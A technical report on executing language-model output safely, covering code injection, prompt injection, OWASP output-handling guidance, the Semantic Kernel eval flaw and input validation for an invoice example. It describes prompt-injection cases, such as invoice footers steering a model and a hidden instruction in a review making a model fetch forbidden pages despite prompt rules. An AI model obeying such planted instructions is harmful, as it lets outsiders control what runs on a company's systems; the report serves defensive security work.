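# Executing a language model's output safely: input checks, read-only files and the limits set by prompt injection

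## How a language model's output ends up being executed

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it does nothing else, but many applications pass its reply to a second program, which may store a date in a database, use an amount in a calculation, or run the reply as code. "Model output" here means any text or structured value that a language model produces and another program uses. A mistaken reply can mislead a person who reads it, and it can delete files if a command shell or Python interpreter runs it. The text that led to the mistake may have come from someone unknown to the company running the application.

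Model output reaches running code in one of two ways. With a *fixed script*, a programmer writes and reviews the program in advance, and the model supplies only the values the program works on. With *generated code*, the model writes a program or an expression while the application is running. The programmer of a fixed script decides what the machine will do before any outside text arrives, whereas with generated code that decision is made again at every run and depends on everything the model has read up to that point.

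*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual path for generated code. A user types a question into a web page, and the application passes it to a framework, a library such as LangChain that manages communication with the model. The framework inserts the question into a prompt prepared for that kind of task. The model replies with code, the framework executes it, and the web page displays the result. Usually only a text template separates the user from the model, though a developer may have the impression that there is more. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems in this way. An attacker could word a "problem" so that the model writes a program that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

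### Why a fixed script is the better choice

A fixed script is preferable to generated code wherever it can do the job, mainly because someone can review it in advance. The script they review is the same one that will run next month, whereas generated code can't be read until the model writes it, and the next program will differ. Checking the request instead of the program does not solve this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many differently worded prompts can lead to the same code.

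A fixed script also limits what a bad value can do. If the script only adds numbers, a wrong number gives a wrong sum, but it does not open a network connection or read another department's files, because no line of the script does either. The limit is weaker when a script uses a value as a file name or web address, because whoever controls the value then has some control over which file or address is used. However, a reviewer can find and count the lines that do this.

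The rule is consistent with the current advice of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security risks many developers use as a baseline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP recommends assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and therefore restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The rule restricts those outputs very tightly, to three input fields of a program that somebody has already read.

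A fixed script is less flexible because it answers only the questions its author foresaw. A company can widen the range somewhat by writing a dozen scripts and letting the model pick one by name, with the application refusing any name not on the list. The model's output is then still a value. Generated code is justified when the questions are too varied for a set of fixed scripts, but not merely because it is quicker to set up.

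### A running example: supplier invoices

Suppose a company receives invoices from several hundred suppliers, and a language model reads each invoice and extracts the supplier, the date and the amount. In the first version of the system, the *totals script*, a fixed script uses these values to add up what the company owes for each month. In the second, the *question tool*, an employee types a question such as "Which suppliers have become more expensive since March?" and the model writes a program that computes the answer from the invoice records.

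Both versions need a *launcher*, the trusted program that checks the inputs, starts the run and collects the results. The launcher works on the *host*, meaning the company's own machine and accounts. The program it starts should work in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system resources a running program can use. Four parties then have some influence over what happens:

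| | Totals script | Question tool |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Starts the monthly run, but cannot change the calculation | Words the question and so shapes the program |
| Supplier | Writes the text from which the model takes the values | Writes text that ends up in the data, and shapes the program too if the model reads that text before writing it |
| Model | Supplies three values for each invoice | Supplies every line of the program |
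| Launcher | Fixes which script runs, on which values, within which limits | Fixes which checks the program must pass and what it can reach |

The supplier is the party that developers most easily overlook. A supplier has no account on the system and never sees the question tool, yet the model reads what the supplier wrote. Invoices, like emails, web pages and many database fields, are therefore *untrusted text*, meaning text that an attacker may have written or altered. Nearly all suppliers are honest, but an attacker needs only one supplier's stolen mailbox to send a malicious invoice. Suppliers could always overstate an amount, even on paper, but using a model also lets one invoice affect something other than its own figures. If the model reads twenty invoices in a single request, words on one of them may change what it extracts from the other nineteen.

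In the question tool, supplier text can influence the program only if the model reads it before finishing the program. That can happen in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a developer adds a few sample rows to the prompt to show the model the column formats, and one of those rows contains a free-text description. Or the first program fails, and the application sends the model the error message, including the invoice line that caused the error, for a second attempt.

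An employee who is allowed to ask about invoices may not be allowed to read the payroll on the same server, but a generated program runs with whatever access the launcher gives it, not with the employee's own. The model can do damage without hostile intent, for example by misreading a decimal comma or writing a loop that never ends. The launcher is the only part of the system whose behaviour the company fully controls, and nothing that an employee, a supplier or the model writes should be able to change that behaviour.

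### Code injection and prompt injection

*Code injection* is an attack in which an interpreter parses a value as part of a program because someone pasted the value into the source. The pasting has a name of its own, *interpolation*: building source code or a command by putting a value into a text template. Suppose the author of the totals script took this shortcut, and the launcher creates a line of Python for every invoice from the template

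`total = total + {amount}`

One invoice shows a price of 1200 and a discount of 200, and the model returns the amount as "1200 - 200". The finished line is `total = total + 1200 - 200`, and Python does the subtraction. The total is correct, but Python has parsed a value as code, and it will execute other operations in the amount field too. If the script had read the amount from a file and converted it to a number, the conversion would have failed and the launcher could have set the invoice aside. A file used in this way is a *data channel*, a way to give a program a value without any parser treating the value as code. Interpolation flaws of this kind have also been found in widely used frameworks.

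*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that a model reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an invoice's footer might contain an instruction for any software that processes it to write the supplier's name in capital letters. If the model complies, the supplier, rather than the company, has decided how the name looks, even though no interpreter has treated data as code and the name is ordinary text that would pass any reasonable check. In the question tool, a similar footer might contain an instruction to round totals to the nearest hundred. The model would then write a valid program with a rounding step that the employee never requested.

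Infosecurity Magazine defines prompt injection more broadly, to include input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This report uses the narrower sense, which requires an attacker, because the defences differ according to who wrote the text.

Prompt injection acts on the model before it produces any output, whereas code injection acts when a program passes that output to a parser. Preventing code injection therefore doesn't prevent prompt injection. If a company moves every value into a data channel, it removes code injection from the totals script, but prompt injection still causes the supplier's name to arrive in capitals.

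The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. Databases have long supported *parameterised queries*, in which the application sends the command and the values separately so that the database cannot confuse them. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP's 2026 text on prompt injection finds no clean equivalent for models. A model receives instructions, user questions and retrieved documents in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them.

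Attackers can also combine the two. A hidden instruction in an invoice makes the model return a crafted value, and a careless template turns that value into code. Passing the value through a data channel prevents the second step, even if the hidden instruction has changed the model's output. This protection doesn't work for generated code, because the application executes the model's output by design. A supplier who influences the generated program therefore influences what runs, even if no one has confused a value with source text. Researchers have steered Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, this way through text in the material it was given to read. Security writers call the worst outcome of either route *remote code execution* (RCE), which means that someone elsewhere gets a machine to run code of their choosing.

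### What OWASP means by improper output handling

The OWASP category *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it passes to other components. *Validation* means accepting a value only if it meets stated rules. *Sanitisation* means altering or filtering a value or a program to remove what could be harmful. OWASP's examples include passing model output straight into a system shell or into `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. They also include running database queries without parameters and building file paths from unchecked model output.

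OWASP reasons that whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so an application that acts on the output gives those people indirect access to its functions. OWASP's first recommendation is therefore to treat the model like any other user and check its output accordingly. The comparison is useful to a reviewer because a competent developer who would never paste the contents of a public web form into a shell command may still paste in a model's reply, since it came from a service the company pays for.

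OWASP has renumbered its category for output handling twice. It began as LLM02, Insecure Output Handling, in the 2023 list, then became LLM05 in the 2025 edition and LLM10 in the August 2026 edition. An audit finding labelled "LLM05" without a year could therefore refer to output handling or, under the 2026 numbering, to poisoned training data.

The output-handling entry fell from fifth place to tenth, but this does not show that the flaw has become rare. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes determined 75 per cent of the new ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents determined the other 25 per cent. Other risks rose past this one, including *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, and which went from sixth to third. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026),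 the output-handling entry now also covers terminals and code editors that act on control sequences in displayed text, and programs that automatically fetch any external resource mentioned in model output. Respan adds insecure code that programming assistants produce at scale.

If the model reads 12,000 as 1,200 and the totals script adds it, OWASP classifies the error as misinformation, whereas improper output handling means using an output unsafely, whether or not it is correct. For the subtraction in the template above, the output was correct but the handling was bad. The 2026 list covers models used as components of an application. Help Net Security quotes the project leads as assigning models that call tools and carry memory between sessions to a second list, for agents. The totals script is clearly a component, but the question tool is a borderline case, so its reviewers would benefit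 from reading both lists.

### How common the flaws are

Nobody has a good figure for how many applications execute model output unsafely. The available evidence is one early search for such flaws and one recent count of published security notices.

In the first years of language-model frameworks, Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that searches the frameworks for vulnerabilities. It started from functions that execute code, such as `exec` and `eval`, and traced backwards through the source code of eleven frameworks to find which public functions could reach them. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. Thirteen were entered in the public register of known vulnerabilities, six of them with a severity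 score of 9.8 out of 10.

The team then collected 51 live applications that seemed likely to be affected and attacked 17 of them successfully, 16 through code execution and one through a database query. Some models invented plausible results instead of running code, so the testers checked for execution by asking for things like the hash of a random string, which a model of that time could hardly produce without computing it.

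The one-in-three figure is not a rate for applications in general, because the team picked these 51 for their apparent use of vulnerable frameworks. The software is also old; the version of LangChain tested was 0.0.232. A smaller result, on the early agent program Auto-GPT, is less dated. LLMSmith found two paths to code execution there but no vulnerability, because Auto-GPT ran its generated Python inside containers, cut off from the host's data and privileges. This fits poorly with the researchers' doubt, in the same paper, that conventional sandboxes were practical for such frameworks, since they are bulky and might interfere with normal functions.

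The recent count comes from Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's database of security advisories, the notices that tell users of open-source packages about a vulnerability, for the period from January 2025 to January 2026. Their keywords included general terms such as "llm", the names of model vendors and the names of frameworks. The search returned 295 advisories on 133 packages. Each advisory carries labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming flaws, and these were the most frequent labels relevant to executing model output:

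| Weakness | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Command injection into the operating system's shell (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 |

Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into objects inside a program. It is unsafe when the storage format can carry instructions as well as data, because those instructions can run while the file is being read, before the program uses its contents. Across the whole set, Shifat and colleagues found no new class of implementation weakness specific to language models, so developers can still use the established fixes for these flaws.

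An advisory can carry several labels, so the rows do not sum to the number of advisories. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories on packages unrelated to language models. More importantly, a code injection label on a model-related package does not mean that model output was injected, and GitHub's records have no field that shows whether it was. The count also excludes unpublished flaws, so it would not include any in the totals script, which one company wrote for its own accounts.

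Two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories on packages with a definite or possible link to language models and sorted them by OWASP's 2025 categories. Improper output handling applied to 12 advisories, and prompt injection applied to 18, including 10 of those 12. In one advisory the researchers describe, an attacker's text in the prompt influenced the arguments of a tool, and the system passed them on to be executed without checking them. The sample is small and the sorting involved judgment, but the pattern matches the invoice example, in which an attacker's text reaches the model and ordinary code carelessly executes the model's output.

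## Keeping model output out of the program's source text

In a fixed script, the mistake is usually interpolating the model's output into the source text. A programmer can remove this step entirely, often by changing only a few lines of code. The fix works whatever the output contains, so nobody has to predict what an attacker might write.

### How a value turns into code

Suppose the launcher builds a line of the totals script for each supplier from this template:

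`if supplier == '{name}': total = total + amount`

For a supplier called Hartmann the finished line is correct. For a supplier called O'Brien it is

`if supplier == 'O'Brien': total = total + amount`

and Python stops with a syntax error. Joining two pieces of text leaves no record of where the template ended and the name began. Python receives a single run of characters and applies its grammar, under which an apostrophe opens a string and the next apostrophe closes it. The string is therefore `'O'`, and the parser takes `Brien` for the next piece of the program.

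The name O'Brien only makes the run fail. An attacker would choose characters after the apostrophe that form valid Python, and the line would then run without an error. A developer who tests the script only with names that have no apostrophe, such as Hartmann, will notice neither problem.

The same thing happens in GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically, for example when someone proposes a change to a software project. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that a developer can write expressions between `${{` and `}}` in a shell script, and the service replaces them with their values before the shell starts. In GitHub's example, a script checks whether the title of a proposed change begins with a certain word. A quotation mark in the title ends the string early, and the shell runs what follows as a command. Attackers can also use branch names and email addresses, which are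 less obvious routes but allow a surprising range of punctuation. Expressions pasted into JavaScript have the same flaw, which an attacker could use to steal secrets or add a backdoor to the project (GitHub, 2023).

A parameterised query avoids all this by having a placeholder where the value belongs:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The database parses this text first, which settles that the query adds up one column and makes one comparison. The name arrives after parsing, so the apostrophe in O'Brien is just another character. Placeholders can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, which the application should pick from a fixed list. Some database libraries only imitate placeholders by escaping the value and sending the joined text, so the protection depends on how good the library's escaping is.

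### The hotel search in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building applications in which a language model can call functions. In February 2026, a flaw in its Python version was listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-26030. The framework's developers had anticipated the danger, but the checker they built to prevent it failed.

Microsoft demonstrated the flaw on a small hotel-finding assistant. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function and supplies "Paris" as the city. The framework discards the hotels in other cities and then ranks the remaining ones by how closely they match the request. To discard the other cities, it built a filter as text:

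`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a short Python function without a name. The framework passed this text to `eval`, which turned it into a working function, and then applied that function to each hotel. The template has the same weakness as the one that failed on O'Brien, and the city inserted into it comes from a model whose choice depends on everything it has read. An attacker needed a way to get text to the model and an application that used the search plugin with the framework's in-memory store in its default configuration. A single prompt was then enough to start the calculator program on the machine running the assistant. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for a program of the attacker's choice.

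Before `eval` ran the filter, the checker parsed its text into a *syntax tree*, the structured form of a program that a parser produces, and rejected anything other than a lambda. It then searched the tree for names on a *blocklist*, a list of what to refuse, with everything else allowed. The list included `eval`, `exec` and `open`. The framework then ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed, so that a hostile filter that passed the checks would have no `open` to call.

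The lambda rule covered only the outer form of the filter, and a lambda's body can hold a hostile expression as easily as a comparison. The blocklist lacked several names the researchers used. Removing the built-in functions made no difference because the attack never called them directly. Python links every value to its type and every type to other types, so an expression can start from an ordinary value and follow these links to parts of the interpreter that load modules and run commands. The researchers also found that the validator checked plain names and attributes written with a dot but ignored square brackets, which can offer another route to a forbidden name. Their attack did not need this gap.

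Microsoft describes a repair in four layers:

- An *allowlist*, which is a list of what to permit while refusing everything else, covers the kinds of element that may appear in the syntax tree, such as comparisons, arithmetic and literal values.
- Another allowlist covers the functions that a filter may call.
- A blocklist covers the attributes that lead from a value to its type and onwards.
- The only bare name that a filter may contain is the lambda's own parameter, `x` in the example.

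The allowlists matter most, since an element that nobody thought of now fails the check instead of passing it.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives 1.39.4 as the first repaired version, but accounts of what that version changed differ. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) and Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, which analyses the patch itself, mention only a block on dangerous attribute names. The four layers may have arrived over several releases. Release notes on NewReleases list a change that "inversed" the in-memory filter logic in version 1.39.2 and a further refinement of the filter in version 1.41.0. A team that stopped at 1.39.4 therefore has reason to upgrade to 1.41.0 or later. Upgrading does not show whether anyone used the flaw beforehand, so Microsoft also advises searching the logs from the vulnerable period for unexpected programs and network connections started by the assistant.

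### Would an ordinary function have been enough?

All four layers inspect a program that did not need to exist. The filter compares one field with one value, and an ordinary function can do that:

```
def in_city(hotel, city):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Python parses these two lines once, when it loads the application. The city arrives later as an argument, which Python does not parse as code. A city name full of Python code would match no hotel, so the search would return nothing. A plain comparison function would have removed the flaw as Microsoft describes it, and this search would have needed no checker.

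According to Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025), developers used to write Semantic Kernel filters such as `equal_to("category", "AI")`, which takes the field and the value as separate arguments. Version 1.34 replaced these with lambdas, partly so that code editors could complete them and catch mistakes. A lambda that a developer types into the application's source is as safe as any other line a colleague can review. But the default search filter had to contain a city known only at run time, and the framework built that lambda by pasting the city into its source text.

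It could have produced a function instead. In the source file that builds the filter, Microsoft (2025) allows a filter to be either a string or a callable, which is anything Python can call as a function. The same file builds the default filter as text, but it writes the value with `repr`, which can turn a string into the Python source for that string. For O'Brien, `repr` returns `"O'Brien"`, so the apostrophe does no harm. This is sound for plain strings but not for every kind of object, because a class can define its own `repr` and return any text.

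The in-memory store doesn't need filters in text form, because it runs inside the application and has no query language to translate them into. A framework that also works with remote databases has to translate its filters into their query languages. Text is easier to translate than a compiled function, but a small record holding the field, the operator and the value would be enough. If the application lets the model compose its own conditions, however, the filter is generated code and does need a checker.

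A comparison function would not have stopped a prompt injection from changing Paris to Lyon. Microsoft disclosed the flaw together with CVE-2026-25592, which concerned moving files between a sandbox and the host. After both flaws, it advised treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

### Escaping or checking a value before pasting it

Developers who keep the template usually try *escaping*, which means altering special characters so that the parser reads them as ordinary ones. The right alteration depends on where the value is inserted. Standard SQL doubles an apostrophe inside a string, Python puts a backslash in front of it, and Bash has no way to escape an apostrophe inside single quotes. In Python, an escaping function must also handle backslashes and line breaks, since a value that ends in a backslash can disable the template's closing quotation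 mark. Escaping can also fail when the template has no quotation marks around the value. In `total = total + {amount}`, the value "1200 - 200" contains nothing to escape, and Python does the subtraction.

Escaping also has to cover every value. The .NET version of Semantic Kernel automatically encodes special characters in the values that developers insert into prompt templates. This encoding did not reach custom types or collections, so developers could rely on protection they did not have (Microsoft, 2025). The framework now raises an exception for such values, and developers must encode them by hand and explicitly switch off the automatic encoding for them.

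Some developers also add their own filters. In *SQL injection with Jinja 2*, the user eram published a function for database queries that rejects forbidden sequences and then doubles the apostrophes. The code includes a warning that this is less secure than parameterised queries. There is little reason to write such a function if a placeholder is available.

Checking a value is also no substitute for keeping it out of the source text. elttam's *Flowise Sandbox Escape to RCE* (2026) describes a flaw in Flowise, an open-source platform for assembling AI applications from ready-made blocks. One block took a web address from its settings, confirmed that it was valid and pasted it between quotation marks in a JavaScript program. A valid address can contain a quotation mark after the hash sign, so an address could pass the check and still end the string early. The injected code then ran in a sandbox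 library that the researchers could escape. The address came from a logged-in user, but one supplied by a model would have been pasted into the program the same way.

The check in Flowise tested whether the text was a web address, which is different from testing whether it was safe between two quotation marks in JavaScript. A check that ensures the text is safe there today may stop doing so when someone edits the template. The same short program took the body of its web request from a variable that the application supplied separately, and it could have taken the web address the same way.

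### When encoding is sound

*Base64* is a way of writing any data with 64 characters: the unaccented letters, the digits, `+` and `/`, with `=` as padding at the end. In Base64, O'Brien becomes `TydCcmllbg==`. The launcher can paste this into a Python program and let the program decode it:

`name = b64decode('TydCcmllbg==').decode('utf-8')`

This is much better than escaping, because no value can produce a quotation mark, a backslash or a line break. It is sound under four conditions:

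- Trusted code encodes the whole value. Asking the model to reply in Base64 gives no protection, since the model may return something else.
- The encoded text stands inside quotation marks. Without them, Python would read the letters as the name of a variable.
- The finished program does the decoding while it runs. If the launcher decodes the value while it is still assembling the source, the original characters are back in the template.
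- The decoded value goes to code that treats it as data, and not to `eval`, a shell or another template.

The developers of Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, arrived at this arrangement for a different reason. Dify builds a program that contains each piece of custom code and its inputs. In May 2024, a contributor noted in the GitHub discussion *improve* (2024) that the Python version encoded its inputs in Base64, while the JavaScript version pasted them in as JSON, a plain text format for data. The versions differed because Python writes `True` with a capital letter and JSON does not, so JSON pasted into Python source may fail. JavaScript avoids this problem because its own notation for data is almost identical to JSON. The contributor then changed both versions to convert the inputs to JSON and encode the result in Base64.

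Nobody in that exchange mentioned attackers, but the result meets the conditions above. The launcher encodes everything, the encoded text sits between quotation marks, and the running Python program decodes it and parses it as JSON. The uniform rule is also easier to review than the old one, which made the safety of the JavaScript version depend on how closely two notations agree.

Dify's developers later had to extend the method to templates that users write in a language called Jinja2. Dify pasted these templates into a Python program between triple quotation marks, and quotation marks and line breaks inside a template could break the program. Encoding the template in Base64 solved that. However, Jinja2 still executes the template's instructions after decoding, so encoding protects only the surrounding Python program and would not make a template written by a model safe to run.

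Even when the encoding is sound, the script differs slightly at every run, so the launcher cannot simply compare it with the reviewed copy before starting it. A later programmer may also tidy up the encoding without knowing why it was there. Passing the values separately keeps the script byte-for-byte identical.

### Four ways to hand over a value

For scripts written directly into a workflow, GitHub's *Secure use* recommends an *environment variable*, a named piece of text that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. In GitHub's example, a hostile title pasted into the script runs an injected command that lists the project's files. When the same title is passed through a variable, the script instead reports that the title does not start with the expected word.

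This repair is easy to undo by accident. GitHub's *Code injection*, which documents a rule in GitHub's code scanner, includes a script that stores the untrusted text in a variable but then reads it back through a `${{ }}` expression, which pastes the text into the source again. The script has to read the variable with the shell's own notation, such as `"$BODY"`, or through `process.env` in JavaScript. GitHub prefers to avoid the inline script altogether and pass the text as an argument to a separate program, which amounts to using a fixed script.

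If the launcher starts that program with `subprocess.run(["python3", "totals.py", name])`, Python passes each item in the list to the operating system separately, and on Linux no shell parses the name. If the launcher instead joins the items into one string and sets `shell=True`, it is again inserting the name into a template, this time for a shell command.

Besides arguments and environment variables, a launcher can use *standard input*, a stream of data that a program reads while it runs, or an ordinary file. The limits in this table are for Linux with its usual settings:

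| Channel | Size limit | Who else can read it | Do child processes inherit it? | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line argument | 128 KiB each, about 2 MiB in total | Often every user of the machine | No | A value that begins with a dash |
| Environment variable | 128 KiB each, within the same total | Other programs under the same account, and administrators | Yes | Missing quotation marks in a shell script |
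| Standard input | No fixed limit | Normally nobody else | Yes, as an open stream | Unclear boundaries between values |
| File | Disk space or quota | Anyone with permission to read the file | Not as such, but they can usually open it | Someone replaces the file before the script reads it |

The size limits rule out two of the channels for the totals script. If each invoice is about 100 bytes, 2,000 invoices come to 200,000 bytes, but a single argument or variable can hold only 131,072. The launcher could split the data across several arguments, but that would add complexity for no benefit.

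Arguments are the most exposed channel, because the list of running programs usually displays them. GitHub warns that when jobs share a machine, one job can read secrets from another's command line. Bank details and salaries are secrets, even if a supplier's name may not be. Environment variables are less visible from outside, but every program the script starts receives a copy unless the script removes them. Error-reporting tools sometimes record them too.

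An argument that begins with a dash can cause trouble because many programs treat it as an option. A credit note for 200 may reach the script as `-200`, and an attacker could choose a value that matches a real option, such as one that names an output file. This is not code injection, since the program is working as designed. Many programs accept `--` to mark the end of the options, and many also accept the form `--amount=-200`, which ties the value to its option. The reviewer should confirm that the program supports the form the launcher uses.

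When a program receives model output through environment variables, the launcher must choose the variable names, because a model that could set any variable could change `PATH`, which determines where the system looks for programs. In a shell script, a variable without double quotation marks around it can split into several words, and the shell may expand an asterisk in it into a list of files. In arithmetic, Bash also evaluates a variable's content as an expression, which can contain commands, so a script that does arithmetic on untrusted values is safer in Python. In 2014, researchers discovered a flaw in Bash, known as Shellshock, that made it run commands hidden in environment variables as it started up.

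Standard input avoids most of these problems, but the script needs a way to find where each value ends. If the launcher writes one supplier per line, a name that contains a line break becomes two suppliers. A single JSON document solves this, since JSON represents a line break inside a string as `\n`. The program must come from somewhere else, because an interpreter that reads its source from standard input would treat the values as more source code. A child process can also use up part of the stream before the script reads it.

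For the totals script, a file is the best choice. It has room for all the invoices, and the company can keep it with the results and repeat the calculation later. GitHub points out that one job can tamper with another by leaving files in a shared directory, so the file must be in a directory that other programs can't write to. The launcher can mount the file read-only so that the script can't change it.

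All four channels protect only the step from the launcher to the script. If the script reads O'Brien from a file and then pastes the name into a database query, the same flaw reappears in the query.

### Why the file should contain plain data

A data channel helps only if reading the data cannot run code. JSON can express text, numbers, true and false, an empty value called null, lists, and groups of named fields. Python's standard JSON parser turns these into the matching basic Python values by default. A JSON file may still contain a false amount, but if it contains the text of a program, the parser returns that text as a string without executing it. The script must use such a parser. Early web developers often read JSON by passing it to JavaScript's `eval`, which treated the data as source code.

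Python's own storage format, *pickle*, can save almost any Python object, including objects of classes the programmer has defined. Rebuilding such an object may require calling a function, so a pickle file is a series of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Whoever writes the file can choose the function. The call happens during loading, so a check on the finished object comes too late. This is the usual form of unsafe deserialisation in Python.

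If the launcher takes three plain strings from the model and pickles them itself, loading the file only returns those strings. If someone else can write or replace the file, however, loading it can call functions that person chose. A reviewer must therefore establish who could have changed a pickle file since the launcher wrote it. A tampered JSON file can contain wrong values but cannot make the parser call a function. Pickle has no advantage for three fields per invoice that would justify the extra review.

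YAML, which many programs use for configuration, can describe plain data, but some loaders in the Python library PyYAML also construct arbitrary objects, though the function `safe_load` does not. Some libraries add the same ability to JSON by storing a class name next to the data, which creates the same danger.

The format matters even more for data the program sends back to the launcher. If the question tool's generated program returned its answer as a pickle file and the launcher loaded it, the program could run code on the host without breaking out of the sandbox.

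## Checking the values before the script receives them

A value in a data file can do harm through what the totals script does with it, even though it cannot become part of the script's source. Suppose the script writes one report per supplier and names each file after the supplier. In a file path, two dots stand for the directory above, so a supplier name containing dots and slashes can make the script overwrite a file outside the reports folder. Very large values are another problem. If the script prints a line for every month up to the latest invoice, a single invoice dated 9999 produces more than 95,000 lines.

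Some values do harm only when another program opens the results. Most spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign, a plus, a minus or an at sign as a formula. A supplier's name that begins with an equals sign can run as a formula that reads neighbouring cells, and some formulas can send what they read to a web address. CSV, the plain-text table format that scripts often write, has no way to mark a cell as text. Banning those first characters everywhere would also reject legitimate values, such as a credit note for `-200.00`. Writing names as text cells in the spreadsheet program's own format is better.

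*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how model output reaches database queries, web pages, templates, shell commands and requests to other servers. The weakness is usually in the component that receives the value, and the model only gives an attacker a way to reach it. Checking a name cannot make it safe for all these uses, because a correct name such as O'Brien has to pass even though its apostrophe can break a query. The query still needs a placeholder for the name, and the web page still needs code that encodes special characters.

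The checks belong in the launcher's code, not in the prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant whose model could fetch any web address, including administrative pages that outsiders could not reach. They then listed the permitted addresses in the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every attack typed into the chat, but when they hid the attack in a concert review, one of the seven models, Llama 3.3, fetched the forbidden page in all ten trials, up from six without the list. They recommend that the model supply only an event identifier, which the application checks and turns into an address.

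### The order of the checks

For each invoice, the launcher should:

1. limit the size of the model's reply;
2. parse the reply once, refusing repeated names and anything outside the JSON standard;
3. test the result against a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, their types and their permitted form;
4. test that dates exist and that numbers lie within a sensible range;
5. normalise the text, then test its characters and length;
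6. compare the values with the company's own records;
7. write the checked values to a new file.

The size limit comes first because parsing malicious JSON can use considerable processor time and memory. The Python documentation's *json* page recommends limiting the size of untrusted JSON for this reason. An invoice record takes about 100 bytes, so a limit of 2,000 bytes is generous.

Parsing once matters because two parsers can read the same text differently. If a JSON object contains the name `amount` twice, many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error and others return both, according to the JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). The launcher might therefore check an amount of 90.00 while the script, reading the original text with another parser, adds 9,000.00.

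Python's parser silently keeps the last value. It also accepts `NaN`, short for "not a number", which the standard forbids. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with a floating-point NaN is false, so the value passes a test such as "reject if above 100,000" and then turns the whole total into NaN. A few lines of code close both gaps:

```
def no_repeats(pairs):
    record = dict(pairs)
    if len(record) != len(pairs):
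        raise ValueError("repeated name")
    return record

def no_constants(text):
    raise ValueError("not a JSON number")

record = json.loads(reply, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats,
                    parse_constant=no_constants)
```

The number `1e400` still gets through, because Python parses it as an ordinary number that is too large to store and turns it into infinity. The schema below removes this problem by accepting amounts only as text.

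*Normalising* means choosing one form for text that Unicode can represent in several ways. For example, é can be one character or an e followed by an accent. SEI CERT, which publishes secure coding rules, advises normalising before validation and considers a form called NFKC often the most suitable. NFKC also replaces typographic variants with plain characters. For example, it turns a single character that looks like two dots into two full stops, so a test for full stops would miss that character if it ran before normalisation. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* gives the general rule. For a file path, this means working out where the path leads and then testing whether that place is inside the reports folder.

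Normalising can also make text much longer. One Arabic character becomes 18 characters under NFKC, which is why the blog post *Late-Unicode normalisation as a DoS primitive* argues for checking the length afterwards. The launcher should not normalise amounts, because NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "12²" would become 122 and pass the check.

When code compares a value with known records, it should also check that the user has permission to access the matching record. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a shop's chatbot that accepted any order number in the right format and disclosed other customers' addresses, because no code checked whether the order belonged to the person asking.

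Finally, the launcher builds a new record from the values it has checked and discards the model's text. It can replace the supplier's name with the supplier number from the company's list. If the script then names its report files after that number, a strange supplier name can't affect their paths.

### A schema and eight invoices

This schema covers the three fields of the totals script:

```
{
  "type": "object",
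  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["supplier", "date", "amount"],
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 100},
    "date":     {"type": "string",
                 "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "string", "maxLength": 11,
                 "pattern": "^-?[0-9]{1,7}[.][0-9]{2}$"}
  }
}
```

The line `"additionalProperties": false` makes the validator reject any field that the schema does not name. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* (2018) illustrates the risk of accepting extra fields with an application that copies every submitted field into a user's record, which lets a user become an administrator by adding a field called `privilege`.

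The patterns are *regular expressions*, a notation for describing text. In a pattern, `^` and `$` are meant to mark the beginning and end of the value, but OpenSSF's *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* warns that `$` is less strict on many platforms. In Python, it also matches just before a final line break. The launcher can repeat the test with Python's `fullmatch` function, which requires the whole value to match, including any final line break.

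The launcher adds its own rules. The date must exist, must not be in the future and must be at most two years old. An amount must be between -100,000 and 100,000, and the supplier must be on the company's list. "Reject" in the table means the launcher sets the invoice aside for a person to review.

| Supplier | Date | Amount | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `O'Brien` | `2026-09-14` | `"1200.00"` | Accept | Passes every check; the apostrophe is an ordinary character here |
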